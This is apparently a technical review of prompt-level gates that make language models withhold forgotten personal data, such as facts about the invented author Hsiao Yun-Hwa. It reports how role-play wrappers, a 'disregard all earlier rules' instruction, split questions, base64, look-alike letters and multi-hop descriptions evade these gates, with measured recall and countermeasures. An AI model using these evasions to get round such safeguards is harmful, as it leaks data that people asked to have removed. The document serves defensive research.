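Pan and Wang wrapped every TOFU question in one of two fixed texts, either a request for a role-play or an instruction to disregard all earlier rules. For the 20-author request, ICCU's recall rose from 92.5% to 94% and 95%, and false alarms rose from 0.6% to 0.9%. The language model that checks the rules also reads the instruction to disregard them, so it could have obeyed, but there is no sign of this in the results.

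DRAGON's detector caught every TOFU question inside a different role-play text, again with the help of the name match. On WMDP, Wang and colleagues found that the role-play obtained a harmful answer 76% of the time from a model with no protection and 17% of the time from one protected by DRAGON. These rates reflect the whole system, including the instructions that DRAGON adds to flagged prompts, so they don't show how many prompts the detector missed.

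CURaTE has no name match, and its results were worse. Bae and colleagues tested it on RETURN with all the requests in force.

| Change to the prompt | Recall at 0.8 | Recall at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | 78% | 96% |
| Question split into segments | 41% | Over 65% |

The main RETURN tests used a threshold of 0.9, at which the gate would have caught at most 78% of the role-play prompts and at most 41% of the split ones, and probably fewer.

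Splitting harms detection more because it breaks up the question. If the name is in one segment and "profession" and "father" are in another, neither segment resembles the stored question as much as the whole prompt does. The main model can put the pieces together because it reads the full text and can reason about it.

A recall of 96% also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each new framing independently has a 4% chance of getting past the gate, 20 attempts have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since similar framings tend to get similar scores, but a persistent user can also learn from each refusal. Limiting refused prompts per account would help, though it would also affect people whom the gate keeps refusing by mistake.

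### Encoded text

Encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, hide the name and other words that a gate uses, so the embedding model receives what looks like random characters. Bae and colleagues report that base64 "substantially reduces" CURaTE's detection, but don't give a figure.

An encoded question can only reveal forgotten content if the main model can decode it. Large models often can, but a model as small as CURaTE's embedding model probably can't. As operators move to more capable main models, the number of forms that the main model understands but the gate doesn't is likely to grow, unless they improve the gate too.

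### Cleaning up the prompt first

Bae and colleagues suggest checking for encoded or otherwise altered text before computing the embedding. The simplest way to start is to extend the normalisation that a name search already uses.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, defines a conversion called NFKC that turns full-width letters and other variants into ordinary ones. A gate can apply NFKC and delete invisible characters. NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "о" to a Latin "o", because they are different letters, so the gate also needs a table of look-alikes, which Unicode publishes. The table would garble prompts written in Russian, so it is safer to score both the original and the converted text and use the higher score.

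Correcting a prompt's spelling is risky because a spelling checker whose dictionary lacks "Hsiao" may replace the name with a common word, removing the best evidence in the prompt. Approximate name matching handles typos in names better, as long as the names aren't too short.

The gate can try to decode any text that looks like a known encoding and score the result. This works for standard encodings, but a user can invent a new one and include the decoding rules in the same prompt. The operator could refuse any text the gate can't decode, but that would also block legitimate prompts, since programmers often paste encoded data, keys and log files into chatbots. A language model could instead restate each prompt in plain English before the gate scores it. That could handle many alterations at once, including split questions, but it would add a model call to every prompt, and the prompt may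 contain instructions meant to distort the restatement.

Operators whose embedding model isn't multilingual can also translate every prompt into English, but the translator then has to convert the names too. If it turns a Chinese prompt about Hsiao Yun-Hwa into one about "Xiao Yunhua", the name search fails unless that spelling is on the list. A multilingual embedding model avoids translation, but Pan and Wang's results cover only six widely spoken languages, and one of those had a serious false alarm problem.

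### Scoring pieces and whole conversations

To find a question inside a long role-play, the gate can embed each sentence separately and use the highest score, so that the added text doesn't dilute the question. For questions split over several sentences or messages, it can also score groups of neighbouring sentences and the last few messages together.

Each additional piece the gate scores adds another chance of a false alarm. If the gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it would refuse 18% of harmless 20-sentence prompts. To keep the rate at 1% per prompt, it could flag only about 1 harmless sentence in 2,000, which would require a stricter threshold and so let more altered questions through. If the relevant pieces are far apart, no group of neighbouring sentences will contain the whole question. The gate could also score the entire conversation, but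 the conversation's vector would be diluted like that of any other long text.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering CURaTE's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 caught 18 more of every 100 role-play prompts and at least 24 more of every 100 split prompts. Bae and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts CURaTE refused at 0.7 in this test. On TOFU, the same change raised DRAGON's false alarm rate for questions about other authors by 2.28 percentage points.

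Combining the two gates' figures gives only a rough estimate of the trade-off, because the gates use different embedding models. Suppose a million prompts include 10,000 harmless questions about other people and 10 role-play prompts about someone on the list. The lower threshold would catch about two more of the role-play prompts and refuse about 228 more of the harmless questions. Using it would be worthwhile only if a leak were at least 127 times as bad as a wrong refusal. It is easy to argue that leaking weapons knowledge is that much worse, but hard to argue the same about the profession of an author's father.

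An operator could use the lower threshold only for prompts that show signs of alteration, such as mixed alphabets, encoded passages or instructions to ignore rules. Most harmless prompts would then keep the normal threshold. Counting any language other than English as a sign of alteration would be a mistake, because people who write in those languages would be wrongly refused more often.

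## Multi-hop questions and indirect descriptions

A misspelt or translated question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father still mentions her in some form, so a better gate could detect the mention. The question "What does the father of the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* do for a living?" is in correctly spelt English but doesn't name her. To answer it, the main model has to identify Hsiao Yun-Hwa as the book's author and then recall that her father is a civil engineer.

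A question that needs two or more of these steps, or hops, is a *multi-hop question*. The gate runs before the model takes the first hop. Her name and the forgotten fact may appear only in the model's intermediate reasoning, where a gate that reads only the prompt cannot detect them.

Such a gate can link the book to its author only if its own embedding model or classifier has learned the link. It has probably learned the link for Jane Austen, because "the author of *Emma*" and "Jane Austen" appear together in many texts. It almost certainly hasn't for Hsiao Yun-Hwa, since researchers invented her and taught the facts about her to the main model. The gate is also unlikely to have learned such links for most people who file privacy requests, because little has been written about them.

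### Scoring the indirect versions

Suppose the store contains "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" The table shows how six prompts score against this question. The ROUGE-L values are computed with β = 1, counting "Yun-Hwa's" as one word. The cosines are illustrative, except the first, which must be 1 because that prompt is identical to the stored question.

| Prompt | Listed name? | Cosine | ROUGE-L |
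|---|---|---|---|
| What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father? | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What does the father of the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* do for a living? | No | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Which writer on engineering leadership is the child of a civil engineer? | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| When did the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father get its own institution in London? | Yes | 0.75 | 0.55 |
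| When did the profession of the father of the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* get its own institution in London? | No | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| What was the profession of Jane Austen's father? | No | 0.86 | 0.63 |

In the two questions about London, the forgotten fact is in the middle of a longer chain. The answer is 1818, when a group of engineers founded the Institution of Civil Engineers. The model has to identify the father's profession, civil engineer, before it can produce the date, but the profession appears in neither the question nor the answer.

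The only harmless subject in the table is Jane Austen's father, and the question about him scores higher on both measures than every indirect question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so a threshold low enough to stop any of those indirect questions also stops the harmless one. A name search catches the first London question and misses the second.

### Which of these questions are in scope

An answer discloses the same fact whether the question uses a name or a description. For example, "a civil engineer" reveals just as much if the user identifies Hsiao Yun-Hwa by her book instead of her name, because anyone can look up who wrote it.

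A reversed question starts from the fact and asks for the person. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Prince William examples, count reversed questions as in scope. The answer still connects the person to the fact, which the request to forget was meant to prevent. This is true even though the user already has half of the fact, and even though a question about William's father is arguably mainly about William, who may have made no request. If the fact is a diagnosis, asking for the patient's name may do more harm than asking for the diagnosis.

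The main disagreement is about chains with the forgotten fact in the middle. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, take a strict view. If Elon Musk asks for the removal of his personal information, they expect the model to lose the answers to both "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" and "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" In their dataset, a whole chain goes in the forget set if any link in it is to be forgotten. They concede that people may disagree about how many hops to unlearn, because facts are so interconnected that the model could lose much broader knowledge.

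One argument for the strict view is that users can often work backwards from an answer to the forgotten fact. Someone who learns that the profession got its London institution in 1818 can find "civil engineer" with one web search. But many chained answers reveal almost nothing. One test question printed by Choi and colleagues asks which continent contains the home country of the sports team Castres Olympique. Even if the forgotten fact is that the team is French, "Europe" leaves dozens of possible countries. If scope depends on what a correct answer would disclose, the 1818 question is in scope and the continent question mostly isn't. Judging this for each chain is hard to do with a similarity score.

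Sometimes several permitted answers together imply the forgotten fact, even though none of them contains it. For example, a request might cover only the father's job, so the model is still allowed to say that he designed bridges and belonged to a certain professional body. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for this kind of leak. It gives a language model a small graph of facts connected to the forgotten one, each with its confidence, and has it judge whether the forgotten fact follows from that graph alone.

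Whether a gate should block such inferences depends on what forgetting means. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, point out that even a model retrained without a record may reveal what the record said, if other training data implies it. A gate that blocked every such inference would withhold answers that a model never trained on the record might give. The person who made the request is unlikely to care about that distinction. A reasonable compromise is to refuse questions that ask for the conclusion but allow the separate facts, unless one of them reveals the conclusion by itself, as "he designed bridges" nearly does.

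A user can also spread clues over several messages. A follow-up such as "What did her father do?" is clearly in scope if an earlier message was about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. A guessing game is harder to judge. If the user asks whether the father needed a degree, whether he worked outdoors and whether he built things, each answer reveals very little, but twenty of them could identify the job. Refusing from the first question is simpler because the gate doesn't have to track what the user has learned, but it also blocks ordinary questions, such as whether somebody's father went to university.

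### What happens when researchers edit the model

Nobody seems to have published a test of a prompt-only gate on multi-hop questions. Bae and colleagues tested CURaTE on rewordings and look-alikes, which don't add hops. The main multi-hop experiments tested models with edited weights. Their results can't be used to estimate a gate's recall, because an edited model and a gate may fail on different questions.

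Choi and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of chains of two to four Wikidata facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They made models forget single facts by combining negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to disfavour the forgotten answers, with training on a retain set. They then asked both the direct questions and the multi-hop questions that depended on those facts. The table shows how often the correct answer was the model's top prediction.

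| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Multi-hop, before | Multi-hop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 66.8% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 89.1% | 36.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The Llama row is weak evidence of a special problem with multi-hop questions, because the model could still answer two thirds of the direct questions as well. Phi is stronger evidence, because it lost more than half of the direct facts but got slightly better at the questions built on them.

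Top-prediction accuracy also overstates how much of the correct answer a user would get. Llama's written answers to the multi-hop questions covered 29% of the wording of the correct ones, as measured by ROUGE-L recall, both before and after unlearning. By both measures, unlearning barely changed performance on these questions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness with UGBench, their benchmark for how far forgetting spreads. Its forget sets include 96 reversed questions, 73 questions that use another name for the subject and 259 that need one further hop. Each set comes with about three times as many questions that the model should still be able to answer. They tested 13 unlearning methods on two models and report that the existing methods consistently failed to generalise. The models could still recall paraphrased answers, and the forgotten facts remained detectable in their middle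 layers.

Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions with six logical structures. They matched pairs of facts that share an entity and had GPT-4o write a question without mentioning that entity. In one question, about the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, the shared entity is France. A second model split each question into its parts to check that it needed both facts, and another checked that it had only one answer.

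They measured *forget quality*, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before. A score of 100% means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means its accuracy rose. The table shows three of the six methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Task vectors subtract a weight change learned from the forget set, and PALU makes the model less certain about the first words of its answer.

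| Structure of the question | Gradient ascent | Task vectors | PALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% |
| Chain of facts | 82.8% | 63.5% | 11.3% |
| General rule applied to one case | 76.7% | 52.7% | −26.0% |
| Another name for the same thing | 69.1% | 39.8% | 76.0% |
| Several conditions combined | 74.7% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Elimination of alternatives | 33.3% | 34.9% | 78.6% |
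| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6% | 27.6% | 14.6% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors scored slightly better at forgetting on chained questions than on direct ones, the opposite of the result in *Breaking Chains*. But forget quality can't distinguish forgetting from general damage, and a damaged model is likely to fail first on questions that take several steps. The more robust finding is that a good score on chained questions does little to predict scores on the other structures. Elimination questions were the hardest for gradient ascent and among the easiest for PALU.

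A gate would probably produce yet another ranking. An elimination question may have to list the candidates by name, in which case a plain name search could stop it. Questions that combine several conditions never need a name.

Of the studies here, *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts closest to the kinds that a gate handles badly. Its method, ERUF, finds a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes one real person, suppresses it, and trains an adapter to reproduce the suppression. The researchers then tried to recover information about the forgotten people from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often they succeeded with ERUF and with an earlier method, OPT-OUT.

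| Prompt | Before unlearning | OPT-OUT | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77% | 73% | 13% |
| Alias only | 89% | 74% | 22% |
| Description only | 70% | 53% | 21% |
| Clue about a relation | 79% | 55% | 16% |
| Masked name | 40% | 45% | 22% |
| Multi-turn style | 42% | 63% | 24% |
| Mixed query | 40% | 25% | 5% |

ERUF did best throughout, but every indirect route except mixed queries still recovered forgotten content more often than the direct request did. Mahmood and colleagues note that the methods they compared with ERUF weren't designed to resist such attacks. In some stress tests, ERUF also suppressed musicians who weren't meant to be forgotten.

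A gate leaves the model unchanged, so the "before" column is the relevant one for gates. In that column, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters revealed information about the person on 70% of the prompts that contained only a description. This figure measures how often information leaks once a gate lets such a prompt through. How many of these prompts a gate would let through remains unmeasured.

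### Adding related questions to the store

The most direct fix is to store the indirect questions too, but someone has to come up with them first. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the model itself can help generate them. Its system, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description of the person.

1. It asks the model about the person N times and extracts the people, works and events in each answer.
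2. It scores each item by the share of answers that mention it and keeps those above a threshold. An item that comes up in 8 of 10 answers scores 0.8.
3. It asks about the person again in connection with each item it kept, which yields a second ring of items, and so on for a set number of hops. The result is a graph of what the model associates with the person.
4. It follows paths through the graph, favouring strong links, and has the model write questions whose answer is the person, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift.
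5. It also follows paths that avoid the person and writes questions about the neighbours, such as one whose answer is Ed Sheeran.

Li and colleagues use both sets of questions to train the model's weights. A gate could store the first set and use the second as hard negatives when choosing its threshold. The person wouldn't have to send the operator a list of sensitive facts, as they would with most ways of filling a store.

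The method works best for famous people. On TOFU the graph was often sparse and poorly connected, because the invented authors have few links to anything else the model has learned. A sparse graph gives the gate few indirect questions to store, and the graph for a private person is likely to be sparse too.

The store gets too big for people with many connections in the graph. If the system keeps ten items at each step, three hops produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 paths for one person, and more than a million for a thousand people. A larger store causes more false alarms, and these entries cause more than average because they cover subjects that have little to do with the person. If the store contains the London question, the system may well refuse to tell a user when civil engineers got their own institution in London. A request to forget only the father's job could block questions about his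 daughter's book.

In Li and colleagues' training experiments, combining MAGE's questions with negative preference optimisation lowered the score on questions about forgotten celebrities from 0.68 to 0.33, but it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 0.69 to 0.40. This damage came from changing weights, so it doesn't predict a gate's false alarm rate. But it does show how hard it is to separate forgotten content from neighbouring facts, even with a set of neighbour questions made for the purpose.

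A longer store can't contain every chain, because a user can always add another hop. Generated multi-hop questions may be more useful for testing a gate than for filling its store. *GONE* (2026) includes prompts for writing them, which limit two-hop questions to 25 words and three-hop questions to 28, and forbid including the answer. To test a gate, the operator should also ban the person's name, since a name search could otherwise score well without following the hops.

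### Splitting the question

A gate could instead split a multi-hop question into simpler ones. The second question in the table becomes "Who wrote *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership*?" and "What is the profession of that person's father?" Neither part is close enough to the stored question, because the name is missing. Once a model answers the first part and puts "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" into the second, the second part matches the stored question exactly.

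Choi and colleagues tested two systems of this kind. They adapted one from MeLLo, a method for correcting facts in multi-hop answers. GPT-4o splits the question into parts, answers each one and retrieves the most similar forgotten fact from a store. The system refuses if an answer is equivalent to the retrieved fact. This is the closest thing to a test of a gate on multi-hop questions, because the system relies on a store and doesn't change the model's weights, but it checks intermediate answers as well as the prompt.

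Their own system, MUNCH, also needs an edited copy of the model. GPT-4o splits the question into parts, and the original model answers each one. A retrieval model compares each part with the stored facts. If there is no close match, MUNCH measures how improbable the original model's answer is under the edited model. A very improbable answer suggests that the edited model has unlearned the fact, so MUNCH refuses. The table gives top-prediction accuracy on multi-hop questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

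| System | Forgotten chains | Retained chains |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Original model with adapted MeLLo | 17.5% | 84.8% |
| Edited model | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Edited model with MUNCH | 7.4% | 86.2% |

Both systems stopped most of the forgotten chains, but accuracy on the retained ones fell by 9 to 14 points. It is unclear how much of that drop came from wrong refusals. With Phi, the adapted MeLLo scored 81.9% on retained chains, almost the same as the original model's 81.5%, although GPT-4o wrote the same answers in both tests.

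Splitting a prompt creates more chances for a false alarm, as scoring it sentence by sentence does. The operator also has to run a capable model to split and partly answer every prompt, including the great majority that don't involve anyone on the list. Like GUARD, the adapted MeLLo must store the forgotten answers.

Some indirect questions still pass. In the Castres Olympique example, the adapted MeLLo answered "Europe" instead of refusing. The original Llama model also answered "Europe", but reached it through the United Kingdom instead of France. If a splitter makes that mistake, it compares the wrong fact with the store, and the user still gets the right answer. Splitting also fails when several permitted facts together imply the forgotten one, because each part passes on its own.

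### Resolving descriptions first

Ordinary users seldom ask multi-hop questions, such as when an institution for the profession of someone's father was founded in London. More often, they describe an author whose name they have forgotten, or ask a follow-up question that uses "her" instead of a name. The operator can handle these questions without breaking them into steps, by replacing each description or pronoun with the name of the person it refers to and then running the usual gate.

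Replacing the indirect description with a name turns "What does the father of the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* do for a living?" into "What does Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father do for a living?" This raises the question's ROUGE-L score from 0.23 to 0.47. More importantly, the prompt now contains the name, so a name search works and the embedding reflects the right person. The same step can replace the pronouns in follow-up questions. In a two-stage gate like ICCU, it has to happen before the distance check.

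It is difficult to find a model that can resolve these descriptions. Entity linking rarely works for private people, and a small language model has learned about fewer people than the main model. The main model is the best candidate because the descriptions it can't resolve are roughly the ones it couldn't have answered questions about anyway. Using it requires an extra call for each prompt, or at least for each one that contains a phrase like "the author of" or "the man who". The call would also ask the model to name the person it is supposed to have forgotten, so the operator must hide the rewritten prompt from the user.

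When the resolver guesses the wrong person, the gate can refuse a question it should have let through. "The mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI" fits Brian Hood well enough, but "the professor whom ChatGPT wouldn't name" fits at least two people. If the resolver picks the one on the list, the gate refuses a question that may have been about the other. The resolver could pass several candidates to the gate, but then every vague description would be likely to match somebody on a long list.

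Resolving a description to a name also doesn't identify the intermediate facts in a chain. Once the name is filled in, the second London question becomes the first, which a gate for a whole-person request will catch. If the request covers only the parents' occupations, the gate still has to detect that a question about a London institution depends on one of those occupations.

### Checking the draft answer

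Checking the answer avoids some of this guesswork, because the main model has already resolved the description. If its draft answer to a reversed question contains "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", a simple name search finds it.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model, which they call the verifier, to check answers. The main model drafts an answer with instructions to reveal nothing about a given person. The verifier scores the draft from 0 to 10 and explains what the draft reveals. If the score is too low, the main model tries again using the explanation. The researchers set the maximum number of rounds with conformal prediction, which ECO uses to set a threshold. They run the system on sample prompts until each has an acceptable answer, then choose the limit that is enough for 90% of them.

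Across ten pairs of models, the average score for hiding facts about Wikipedia subjects rose from 6.1 to 9.0 after an average of 2.7 rounds. Reversed questions were about as easy to handle as other adversarial ones. They took 5.1 rounds on average, compared with 4.9 overall, but covering 90% of cases required a limit of 14 rounds instead of 12.

The added delay looks small when harmless prompts dilute it.

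| Share of prompts about forgotten content | Average time | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.115 s | none |
| 0.1% | 1.141 s | 0.026 s |
| 1% | 1.376 s | 0.261 s |
| 10% | 3.725 s | 2.610 s |

Dividing the added time by the share of prompts about forgotten content gives about 26 seconds for each such prompt. That delay alone could reveal that the person is on a list. The comparison uses the time at 0% as its baseline, so it leaves out any time the verifier takes on harmless answers.

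The guarantee is only that the verifier will accept the final answer for at least 90% of prompts like the sample ones, and the researchers show that an imperfect verifier lowers this figure by up to its own error rate. If the system reaches the limit, it returns the best draft so far, even though the verifier has rejected it, but an operator could substitute a refusal. An accepted answer can still leak information. In one example, a model was asked when the first Harry Potter book came out, with J. K. Rowling as the person to hide. After 21 rounds, its answer still placed the book in the second half of the 1990s.

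A more basic problem for indirect questions is that, in the tests on real people, the instructions to both models named the person to protect, which is the information a multi-hop question hides. In live use, the verifier would have to compare each draft with everyone on the list, or another component would have to narrow the list first. A checker that reads only the question and the answer "1818" finds neither a listed name nor a profession.

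### Reading the reasoning

The missing link may still appear in the model's reasoning if it writes this out before it answers. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) checks the reasoning one sentence at a time, using a RoBERTa classifier that also reads the prompt and up to two preceding sentences. When the classifier first detects a leak, the system discards the rest of the reasoning and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. The model then continues, and the system checks the final answer as well.

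For the second London question, the main model's reasoning would probably contain a sentence such as "Her father is a civil engineer", which is close to the training examples for the request. The detector doesn't have to resolve the question itself because the main model has already done so.

On questions taken directly from the forget set, REDaCT removed every leak from the final answers. This was an easy test because the detector had trained on the model's reasoning about those same questions. Maccoby and Wang also tested indirect questions, which a language model wrote from groups of about three related forget questions. Without protection, the model leaked forgotten content on all of them. With REDaCT, none of the final answers leaked, and it scored between 0.92 and 0.99 for keeping the reasoning clean. The indirect questions combine related facts but don't chain them through an unstated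 link, so the results support the approach but don't settle whether it works on multi-hop questions.

The system added only 5.9% to the response time on forget questions, because the refusal that replaces the discarded text is short. On questions about other invented authors, it added 0.8% and raised no false alarms. However, the detector was trained on examples of harmless reasoning from the same dataset as those questions, so ordinary traffic might produce more false alarms. Each new forget request also requires labelling more reasoning text and retraining the detector.

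Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that the detector may miss a leak spread over several sentences. The operator also needs access to the full reasoning and, as with ECO's noise, to the model's input layer. And a model can get from the book to the father's profession without writing down the intermediate step, which leaves no sentence for the detector to flag.
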